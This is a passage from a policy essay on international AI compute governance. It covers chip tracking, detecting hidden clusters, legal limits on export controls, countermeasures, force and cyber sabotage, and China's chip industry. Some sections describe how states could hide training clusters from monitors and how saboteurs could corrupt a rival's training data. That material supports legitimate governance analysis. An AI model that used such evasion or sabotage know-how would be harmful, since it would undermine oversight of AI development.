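That remainder is no larger than the errors in the data. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in April 2026 that had inflated its count of other owners' compute by around a million H100-equivalents.

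Investigators may also know who bought a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that the cloud company Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in Malaysia than it had imported. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Chinese government may know where many of these are, and could disclose their locations under a treaty that it joined in good faith. Without its help, American investigators know only who bought the chips and that they are missing.

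Epoch AI's public list of sites covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier figure of 15%. Epoch AI looks mainly for large sites, so sites missing from the list aren't necessarily hidden.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends focusing more on tracking chips than on tracking data centres. Chips are what an AI agreement would regulate, they come from a few factories, and tracking them means governments don't have to open every sensitive computer room to inspectors. This would work best for future chips. Epoch AI finds that Broadcom alone shipped chips equal to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice the unexplained remainder. If governments began tracking every new chip now, the untracked ones would soon be a small share of the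 world's compute, although a million chips could still do a great deal.

### When the owner is hiding

The 10-megawatt floor applies only if nobody is trying to conceal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to hide. Their only upper limit is the million or so chips that nobody can account for, which is not very reassuring because Colossus 2 is about that size.

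The sea is one of the few hiding places that researchers have studied in detail. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It finds power and cooling manageable but repairs extremely difficult. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. On land, a technician can often clean or reconnect the faulty part.

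Satellites would probably not detect the heat from a running underwater site, except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres, which usually means inside the owner's territorial waters, and the site's hum would resemble that of ships and wind farms. Construction would be much easier to notice, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them could lay the site's power cable. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would do better to hide a cluster underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

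Monitors on land also have their best chance of finding a cluster while it is being built. If they started looking later, they would depend more on people who know about it. Nuclear inspectors who search for undeclared sites receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining inspections of suspect sites with infrared images, social media posts and the records of companies that supply data centres. Inspectors could also check the plans of declared buildings for hidden rooms. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs many builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might reveal it, while one of 1,000 chips needs far fewer.

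Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their detection floor of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They call their range for deliberate concealment very uncertain. They also leave out consumer graphics cards, legal obstacles, how the US and China would check each other's enforcement, and what governments would do after finding a violation.

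### How the floor compares with the rules

The table uses the training-compute formula with 40% utilisation and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100.

| H100s | What shows if nobody hides it | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like a hospital's | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
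| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | A very large site with its own substation | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Satellite imagery works fairly well for enforcing a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, like California's, because a developer crossing it within a few months would need a site large enough to see. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is borderline. MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ is far too low to enforce by satellite, since a cluster with chillers like a hospital's could reach it in a month.

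The US remote-access rule has a similar gap. It starts at about 760 H100s, which would reach MIRI's cap in:

10²⁴ ÷ (760 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 38 days

A rule that covers clusters this far below the size satellites can detect has to rely on sales records, customer checks and informants. MIRI's draft treaty would depend on them even more, because it would register any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to enforce with satellites, because 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach it. But Aguirre would also require a licence for any cluster above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, and satellites could easily miss a cluster of that size.

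Inspectors also have to find a cluster soon enough for detection to be useful, an issue raised in a War on the Rocks article that applies arms control methods to AI. Under MIRI's draft treaty, about a week could pass between a complaint and an inspection. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach the treaty's cap in three days, so inspectors would have to find it before the run began.

### Why the necessary compute keeps falling

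Better algorithms will make it possible to train dangerous models on clusters too small to find reliably. Suppose training such a model today takes a month on 100,000 H100s. The number needed to train it in a month would fall to 10,000 in just over two years at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, and in about seven months at the fastest. A cluster of that size is at the edge of what satellites reliably find.

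Better chips also shrink the site needed for a given amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of computing equipment, and projects that it will have 904,000 and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Each 10 megawatts would then support about 23,000 H100-equivalents, up from about 8,400. Cooling equipment reveals how much heat a site produces, so as chips become more efficient, a site small enough to escape notice will hold more compute.

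A developer may also not need all its chips in one place. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results, which takes far less communication than ordinary training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that companies have already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that training spread over small sites could pass 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP fairly cheaply, but that passing 10²⁶ would cost billions of dollars.

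*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a state that splits 100,000 H100s among 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and the state could probably hide a site of that size. Even if the split made training 30% more expensive, a government determined to break a treaty could afford it.

Ansari warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if these methods keep improving. Barnett lists possible responses, such as limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, registering smaller clusters, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Registering smaller clusters would be more intrusive, and a competent adversary might still evade the internet providers' monitoring.

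Models can also gain capability after training, so a regulator may have to watch clusters that only run models, and these clusters can be tiny. But a model that becomes dangerous only with an enormous amount of reasoning would still need a large cluster, which governments might already be monitoring.

### The closing window

Barnett's *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, combines these trends into an argument for acting early. It examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to, and describes fifteen developments that could prevent them. The argument doesn't assume that governments should restrain AI now.

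Barnett considers five of the fifteen almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new ways of building AI, and the creation, public release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips, advances in distributed training and society's dependence on AI. The other four, such as company lobbying and states' refusal to accept inspections, are reversible.

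The developments also make each other worse. For example, better algorithms make each untracked chip more useful, and AI that can do AI research would improve algorithms faster and make limits on human researchers less effective.

Once a dangerous model exists, monitoring the clusters that could train one might no longer be enough, even if nobody released the model. The best openly available models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a single hard drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A government that deleted its model would have no reliable way to prove to a rival that no copy survived. Inspectors would then have to monitor every cluster that could run the model, which is much harder than monitoring those that could train it.

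Barnett adds that nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late, so governments should prepare before they have clear evidence of danger. They should find existing chips, require tamper-resistant location tracking on the next generation and keep chipmaking concentrated. They could also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips, and those buyers would rent computing power from large data centres instead.

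The argument for acting early is strongest for records. A register of chips costs little compared with the chips, and if nobody keeps one, investigators may be unable to reconstruct it ten years later. The argument is weaker for limits on sales, which would immediately disadvantage small buyers and give the largest cloud companies even more control. The lack of a visible deadline is also a questionable reason to hurry, because it would apply equally in any year, even one when it was already too late to act. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may be of little use to a government satisfied with legal liability or company reports.

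### The case that frontier training stays conspicuous

Other evidence suggests that governments will be able to see the most advanced projects for years to come. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to five American companies, and outsiders have estimated the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger without China's help. Rahman agrees that frontier-scale data centres are too large and use too much power to hide.

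Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that decentralized training is growing about twentyfold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that the groups behind it are unlikely to gather enough compute for a frontier run this decade. Large companies have the compute but little reason to spread it across many sites. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

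Better algorithms also help the largest developers, so the most capable model at any time will probably still come from one of the largest sites. A government that mainly wants to know who is ahead, or to slow the leaders, can therefore rely largely on satellites and public records.

But this evidence describes companies that have no reason to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that large runs will probably take place in a few large data centres if they are unrestricted, but that violators would try to train covertly under a treaty that banned them. The size of the leading sites is also weak evidence of how much compute a particular dangerous capability will need in five years. If the main fear is that a rival will pull ahead, inspectors need to find its largest clusters, which will probably remain visible. Preventing anyone from building a model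 above a fixed level of danger will require them to find smaller and smaller clusters each year.

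## Where consent and reciprocity stop

Anyone who finds a cluster still needs a right to interfere with it, either from a contract, the law of the owner's own state, a treaty, or one of the few rules that let a state act against another without its agreement. Export controls already involve little consent, though they are much less forceful than sabotage or missile strikes.

### Four ways to be bound

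A developer in San Francisco publishes a safety framework because California law requires it. The company may resent the duty, but it consents to it loosely, as a citizen consents to taxes, because its employees can vote in state elections and its lawyers and lobbyists can fight the law.

A buyer agrees to controls by contract. The January 2026 rule that reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, published in the Federal Register, set terms for those sales. The Chinese buyer has to check its customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The seller may ship no more than half as many of a product to China and Macau as it ships for use in the US. A Chinese company can refuse these terms by not buying, so its consent is real, but it had no say in them and has few other sources of comparable chips.

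MIRI's draft treaty would bind the governments that consented by signing it, and they could withdraw with 12 months' notice. Under the general law of treaties, it would not bind a state that never signed.

Finally, people can come under a foreign law that nobody in their country agreed to. US export law applies to a chip no matter who holds it. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia may comply with every Malaysian law and still be unable to buy advanced chips unless the seller has a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates this requirement to November 2023.

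American allies have resisted US controls on their companies before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology to build a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this broke international law, several governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington lifted the measures within months. The Europeans could refuse because they could build much of the equipment themselves, which few countries could do with AI chips today.

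### The five countries added in November 2026

In November 2026, BIS singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thought chips might reach China through them. None of the five is under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS will accept comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Foreign governments can ask for changes this way, but only after the rule has taken effect.

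The governments that responded mostly accepted the rule. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) collected the first reactions. Singapore said it did not condone companies that used their ties to the country to break other countries' laws. A Thai vice-minister said Thailand did not want to be a transshipment hub and would look at data centres more closely. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the effects.

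Malaysia has a lot at stake, with nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister told operators to comply with the US chip rule the day before it took effect, but Malaysian officials struggled to enforce it. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that two weeks later the minister was asking Washington for the names of companies that import the chips, because Malaysia lacked proper records of its own.

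Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim then said he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the US, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He would not accept similar limits on Chinese or other foreign companies that make chips there for their own markets. He didn't expect trouble over the American condition, "because we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its chip industry. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that on 6 December he said talks were continuing and a common position among Southeast Asian countries would strengthen their case.

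Malaysia is complying with a rule it did not help write. A negotiated agreement could turn this compliance into the kind of consent that states give to a treaty.

The US government's best answer is that nobody has a right to buy American chips, so a refusal to sell takes nothing away. This argument works for new sales, but it is weaker for a Malaysian operator that already owns its chips and now needs an American licence to rent more than a certain number of them to a company from Shenzhen. The exemption for companies with a US headquarters is also hard to justify to the countries concerned. An American-owned data centre in Johor can import chips without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned one next door can't, even if it keeps better records.

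### The ban on force

Export controls coerce only by withholding something, whereas bombing a data centre falls under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which forbids states to attack each other or threaten to do so. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government that promises to bomb rogue clusters, as MIRI's draft treaty would have its members do, therefore needs a legal justification as soon as it makes the promise.

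The UN Charter allows force in two cases. In the first, the Security Council decides that a situation threatens peace. It can then order economic measures or, if those would be inadequate, military action. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the US, China, Russia, Britain or France. The US and China, the two leading AI powers, could each block action against itself.

The other case is self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether those words require an attack to have begun. Those who say they don't think the drafters meant to keep an older right to act against an imminent attack. In the 1840s, a US secretary of state described that right as requiring a need so urgent that it leaves no moment for deliberation. A few governments, including the US in its 2002 security strategy, have stretched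 "imminent" to cover dangers that are still developing.

The closest precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Israel expected the reactor to produce material for weapons and called the strike self-defence. The Security Council, including the US, condemned it unanimously. Later attacks on nuclear sites have drawn a more divided response, but most states still reject force against a threat that may be years away.

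A training run is not an armed attack, but the broader reading of Article 51 might cover a strike if a government had nearly finished building superintelligence to disarm its rivals. Yudkowsky and MIRI worry most that a company will lose control of its AI. The broader reading fits that case much worse, because no state would be planning to attack anyone.

A treaty can't easily make such strikes legal, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter override those under any other agreement. Signatories could perhaps consent in advance to strikes on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a similar right to intervene in a member state over genocide or war crimes, but lawyers still dispute whether it can use that right without the Security Council's approval. Signatories also can't consent on behalf of a state that hasn't joined the treaty,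 and such a state is the most likely target.

### Countermeasures answer a wrong

Short of force, a state has two ways to put pressure on another. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, distinguishes them in its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often treat them as a statement of the law. The first way is retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful conduct. The commission gives embargoes as an example. Because retorsion is lawful, the US can refuse to sell chips to China without showing that China did anything wrong, provided the refusal breaks no US obligation. China argues that it does, and complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The US replied that this was a matter of national security.

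A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as freezing a government's assets, but that becomes lawful as a response to an earlier wrong. Articles 49 to 51 allow it on these conditions:

- The other state has already committed an internationally wrongful act. A government that is mistaken about this acts at its own risk and may have to answer for the breach.
- The aim is to make that state stop, or repair the damage. Punishment is not a permitted aim.
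- The measure targets only the responsible state. If it also breaks a duty to a third country, it remains wrongful towards that country.
- It involves no threat or use of force and leaves fundamental human rights alone.
- As far as possible, it allows both sides to return to their normal obligations afterwards.
- It is in proportion to the injury.

A response can be proportionate without exactly matching the act that prompted it. In the 1970s France refused to let an American airline change to a different-sized aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The US responded by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles, and a tribunal found this proportionate. The International Court of Justice later found that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately by diverting the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project.

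The main obstacle to stopping a foreign AI project is that a countermeasure must respond to an earlier wrong. No general rule of international law forbids a state from building a large cluster or training a large model, so a government that sabotages such a project can't justify the sabotage as a countermeasure, however dangerous it believes the project to be.

A treaty with a training cap would create that duty. A run above the cap would be a wrongful act, and every other member could probably claim to be injured because, as in a disarmament treaty, each state's restraint depends on everyone else's. The members could then suspend chip deliveries they owed the violator or freeze its assets. They still couldn't bomb it as a countermeasure, and they would have no claim against a state that had never accepted the cap.

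There is one serious argument that a duty already exists. States must take reasonable care that activities on their territory don't cause significant harm to other countries, and the International Law Commission's work on hazardous activities includes a low probability of disastrous harm among the relevant risks. A government that let a company train a possibly catastrophic model without any assessment might breach this duty. But because the duty requires only reasonable care, a government could meet it by assessing the risk and warning and consulting its neighbours, and then let the training run go ahead.

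### Where covert sabotage falls

Supporters of MAIM expect most attacks on AI projects to be secret and digital, and the law on such attacks is the least settled. It is clearer when an operation physically breaks equipment. The *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, treats the Stuxnet worm as a use of force because it wrecked Iranian centrifuges, but records disagreement about whether it amounted to an armed attack. A hack that destroyed a data centre's cooling system and burned out its chips would probably also be a use of force.

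Now suppose the hackers only corrupt the training data, so the finished model performs poorly but no hardware breaks. In 2019 France said that hostile entry into its computer systems can by itself violate its sovereignty, and it did not rule out counting an operation without physical effects as a use of force. Britain's attorney general had argued the year before that international law has no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. On the British view, the sabotage is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on coercing a state in matters it is free to decide for itself. A country's policy on AI research is probably one of those matters, but governments also disagree about what counts as coercion.

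The disagreement lasts partly because a strict rule would protect a government's own networks but also outlaw much of what its spies do abroad. Secrecy also makes it harder to resolve, because customary law develops from what states do and how they justify it, and states rarely admit to sabotage, let alone explain why it was legal.

Even after a treaty breach, secret sabotage would be harder to justify than an open response. The International Law Commission expects the injured state to demand compliance and offer talks before taking a countermeasure. But Britain denies that it must always give notice of a cyber operation, and the commission's articles make an exception for urgent steps. A saboteur without a treaty could plead necessity, which excuses a breach of international law if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. That plea might cover corrupting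 a training run in an extreme emergency, but it would not cover routine sabotage of a rival that was getting ahead.

### The separate test in wartime

The law of armed conflict governs what a state may attack once fighting has begun, which is a separate legal issue from whether it may start fighting. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally, and it allows attacks only on military objectives. A building qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action, through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time; otherwise it is civilian.

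Iran's drone attacks on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 gave lawyers a real case for examining when a data centre is a lawful target. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* finds that selling cloud services to the Pentagon is not enough to make Amazon's data centres lawful targets. The particular building has to serve the armed forces, or be about to. A building that processes intelligence or runs military AI would easily qualify, but one that had only trained a model the military later used would not, because destroying it would no longer hinder the enemy.

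Nobody has shown publicly that any army used these sites. US rules generally require the Defense Department's cloud data to stay inside the US or on the department's bases. The prevailing view is that an attacker must treat a building as civilian if in doubt. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify the data centres' role in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before it fires. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the centres had no present or planned military use, but leaves the final verdict open for lack of evidence.

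The harder case is a data centre that serves both an army and a hospital. Most lawyers treat the whole building as a military objective. The attacker must then weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts damage to civilian servers inside the building as part of that harm, but the US and Israel don't. Backups also affect the balance, since an attacker gains little by destroying one of several copies.

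Moffet and Travers take a stricter view in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. They think the Iranian attacks were likely war crimes and that attacks on data centres are generally prohibited, because a drone can't pick out the military servers in a shared building. They want states to house military and civilian computing separately. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that an army's cloud may run in a neutral country, which could tempt an enemy to strike far outside the war zone.

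Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* says that the advantage gained by attacking a target must be military. Economic or political gain doesn't count, nor does general pressure to end a war. The mere possibility of converting a building to military use isn't enough either. A commercial frontier training cluster is therefore civilian, even if its owner is winning the AI race, unless there is good evidence that the armed forces use it or will.

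The US reads the test more broadly than most states do and would include objects that sustain a war economically, such as oil exports. That reading could work against the US if an enemy applied it to data centres, because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

A strike to enforce a training ban would face the same test, because an attack by one state on another starts an armed conflict. The coalition would have to show that the cluster contributed to military action, which is difficult if it fears an accident. It would also need a legal basis under the UN Charter, and cases that met both requirements would be rare.

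### Who accepts the same limit

The table applies the tests of consent and reciprocity to the main proposals.

| Control | Who has agreed | What the controller accepts for itself |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU legislators, and foreign companies that choose to sell there | The same duties for European companies, with an exemption for military systems |
| US export and remote-access rules | US authorities | No limit on American companies' own compute |
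| Chip Security Act (proposed) | Congress, if it passes the act | No tracking of chips that stay in the US |
| Buterin's weekly signatures | All the major powers, if they ever sign | The same shutdown, armed forces included |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Its signatories | The same training caps, though only the US and China start with a veto |
| MAIM | Nobody | Exposure of its own projects to sabotage |
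| Pivotal act | Nobody | Nothing |

RAND researchers called MAIM's threats "unilateral and coercive", but they place a greater burden on the state making them than export controls do, since a chip ban costs the US only some sales.

### China's answer in kind

"Reciprocity" can mean that two states accept a shared limit, each giving up something that both could otherwise do. People also use the word for retaliation, in which one state responds to another's one-sided control by imposing its own.

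The International Law Commission discusses "reciprocal countermeasures", in which the injured state suspends the duty that the other state broke, or a closely related one. It decided not to require countermeasures to be reciprocal, partly because the injured state may be unable to respond in kind and partly because no state should commit certain wrongs, even in response. But it noted that a matching response is more likely to be proportionate.

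China's Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government take reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm China's security or interests. In October 2025 Beijing announced controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. China refines most of the world's supply. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence even for some goods made outside China, if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The US had long used the same technique for chips, with controls that still apply after a component crosses a border.

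Less than two weeks earlier, BIS had extended its own restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its ownership rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, and China suspended the October controls for a similar period.

China presented the rare-earth rules as ordinary controls to protect national security. When it warned of "countermeasures" after the American rule of November 2026, it used the word in its everyday sense. To use it in the legal sense, China would have to show that the US had first broken an obligation, and China's trade complaint has not settled whether the US did.

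In October 2026 China went further and proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but exempts technology that is already public. It also leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites and apps. That makes the draft looser than the American rule on remote access to chips, although the two cover different things. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

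The rare-earth episode shows that retaliation can restrain a controller, since Washington suspended a rule for a year. But the truce did not limit either country's AI development. Retaliation also works only for a country that can withhold something the other side needs, as China can with rare earths. Malaysia has much less to withhold. In wartime, retaliating in kind can be far more destructive. Moffet and Travers report that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran days after the attacks on Amazon's sites.

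### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the case for unequal rules

States sometimes agree to rules that openly favour others, as they did in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states: the US, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections to verify this. In return, members may use nuclear energy peacefully and get help doing so, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

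The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has consent without reciprocity. It recognises five members as nuclear-weapon states and bars the rest from acquiring the bomb, yet nearly every state has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. An important reason members signed was the promise that their neighbours wouldn't build the bomb either. In 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely. Many have since complained that the five have not kept their commitment to pursue disarmament, and in 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

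A similar bargain over compute would be harder to reach. The nuclear treaty could clearly separate nuclear from non-nuclear states because a nuclear test is a single, visible event, and AI training has no equivalent. The treaty also let countries give up the weapon and keep the power stations, whereas the same AI chips serve armies, hospitals and shops. States that accepted a lower limit on compute would therefore give up more and expect more in return, such as guaranteed access to the best models.

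Still, there is a good case for unequal controls. Equal rules can overlook differences in danger, and a government need not sell a hostile state what it keeps for itself. A shared limit also requires inspections that nobody has yet agreed to, while one state can impose an export control immediately on its own. Equal rules can even favour stronger countries. If every country froze its compute at today's level, the five largest American owners would keep about fourteen times as much as all Chinese companies together, which Beijing would be unlikely to consider fair.

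This case is strongest for chip sales to China, where the US is simply declining to arm a rival. It is weaker for the five countries added in November, because they are not rivals and the rule distinguishes between companies by nationality. BIS could exempt any data centre that passed regular audits, whoever owned it, with little loss of security. Governments such as Malaysia's might willingly sign such a rule.

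## Which measures can be undone

Repealing a control ends it but doesn't undo the damage it did while in force or the ways people adapted to it. This matters when a government is unsure about a control but adopts it because it can repeal it later. A city that closes a bridge for a year can reopen it in a morning, but drivers won't get back the hours they lost, and some of the shops on the far side will have moved.

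The AI Diffusion Rule was easy to undo because the Trump administration dropped it two days before most companies had to comply. US restrictions on chip sales to China would be harder to undo because they have been in place for more than four years, long enough for Chinese companies to have changed what they buy and build.

### China's chip industry under the controls

Washington began with Huawei. In May 2019 it put the company on a list of firms that American suppliers may not sell to without a licence, and in 2020 it stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's chips. *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes 2019 as the year many Chinese technology companies realised that a single chip or supply chain could suddenly become a barrier. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor made by SMIC,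 China's largest chip manufacturer. The processor was more advanced than the October 2022 controls were meant to let China make.

On 1 December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek announced that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. The median wait for the first token of a reply was 277 milliseconds, and the rest arrived at about 138 tokens per second, much faster than anyone can read. DeepSeek also said that each chip earned 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, according to *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (连, 2026).

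These figures describe DeepSeek's own service, and caching improved them by letting the system reuse earlier work on most input tokens. They also concern inference, which is easier than training to move to a new kind of chip. The same software runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek hasn't tied itself to Huawei.

Huawei also has trouble making enough good chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei therefore sells many versions of the Ascend 950, pairing weaker memory with weaker processors. Some of its earlier growth depended on foreign factories. CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million processor dies made by TSMC for the previous generation of Ascend chips.

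It is harder to establish whether the controls caused the growth. The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2019. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and made chips a priority in its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. DeepSeek's skill with hardware also has other origins. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of another Chinese AI company, connects it to the team's background in quantitative trading, where engineers learn to get the most out of their machines, according to 凤凰网.

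The controls did change who wanted Huawei's chips. A Chinese AI company that could buy from Nvidia had little reason to choose a slower chip with worse software. Shan and Patel describe an exchange in which DeepSeek gets compute it can't buy elsewhere and Huawei gets a frontier laboratory to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. DeepSeek's engineers probably wouldn't have put so much work into Huawei's chips if they could have bought as many of Nvidia's as they wanted.

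At the same time, the controls on chipmaking equipment hold back production. SMIC would almost certainly make more and better chips if it could buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch government has never allowed it to have. The controls have therefore probably given China's chipmakers more customers but worse factories than they would have had without them. Any estimate of the net effect is a judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

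The evidence is better on whether China would stop adapting if the controls ended. The US partly reversed them in January 2026, when it reopened sales of the H200, and Tang and Tran found no sign that this slowed China's effort to build its own chips. DeepSeek released its code for Huawei's chips almost eleven months after sales reopened. The Apache 2.0 licence permanently allows anyone to use and modify the code, so other companies can now switch to Huawei with less work. According to TechNode, Huawei has also started offering Ascend 950 computing to customers abroad.

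If the US repealed every control tomorrow, that software would still exist, and Chinese buyers would still have reason to worry that a later president might bring the controls back. The US could resume sales, but China probably wouldn't depend on them as much as it once did. A supporter who thinks the next three years will decide the race may accept this, but can't also describe the controls as a cautious step that the US can reverse if it turns out to be wrong.

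The damage is also partly permanent. A Chinese hospital or university that went without good chips in 2024 can buy them later, but it can't recover the research it would have done in the meantime.

### Stuxnet and the limits of sabotage

Supporters of MAIM compare covert attacks on AI projects to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the US and Israel. It infected the controllers that set the speed of the plant's centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it very fast. It made some centrifuges spin too fast and then too slowly, and hid the changes from the operators.

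David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank that studies nuclear programmes, estimated in December 2010 that the worm might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, or roughly a ninth of those installed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, counted the machines that were actually enriching uranium:

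| Date | Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz |
|---|---|
| May 2009 | 4,920 |
| January 2010 | 3,772 |
| November 2010 | 4,816 |
| February 2011 | 5,184 |

By these counts Iran needed about a year to get from the low point to a new high. Some of the fall may have had other causes, because Iran's centrifuges were unreliable even without sabotage. Obama administration officials told the New York Times in 2012 that the attacks had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. But Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that any setback was brief and that Iran's ability to enrich uranium kept growing.

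Stuxnet's code was harder to contain than the damage it did. It was meant for one plant, but the security company Symantec found that it had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, around 60% of them in Iran. It did little harm elsewhere because it checked for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment before acting. But anyone with a copy could study it, and criminals were still using one of the Windows flaws it relied on years after Microsoft issued a fix.

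Iran also adapted by replacing the machines, searching its networks and investing in its own hackers. In August 2012 different malware wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and American officials blamed Iran. Iran might have built these capabilities anyway, but Stuxnet gave it a strong reason to do so and an example to learn from.

An AI project could recover from similar sabotage faster than Natanz did, because reloading a checkpoint is quicker than building new centrifuges. Faster recovery reduces the harm if the sabotage was a mistake, but also makes sabotage less useful when it is justified. The attacker also can't count on using the same method twice, because a developer that learns how the intruders got in can close that route and look for others.

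### Osirak and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites

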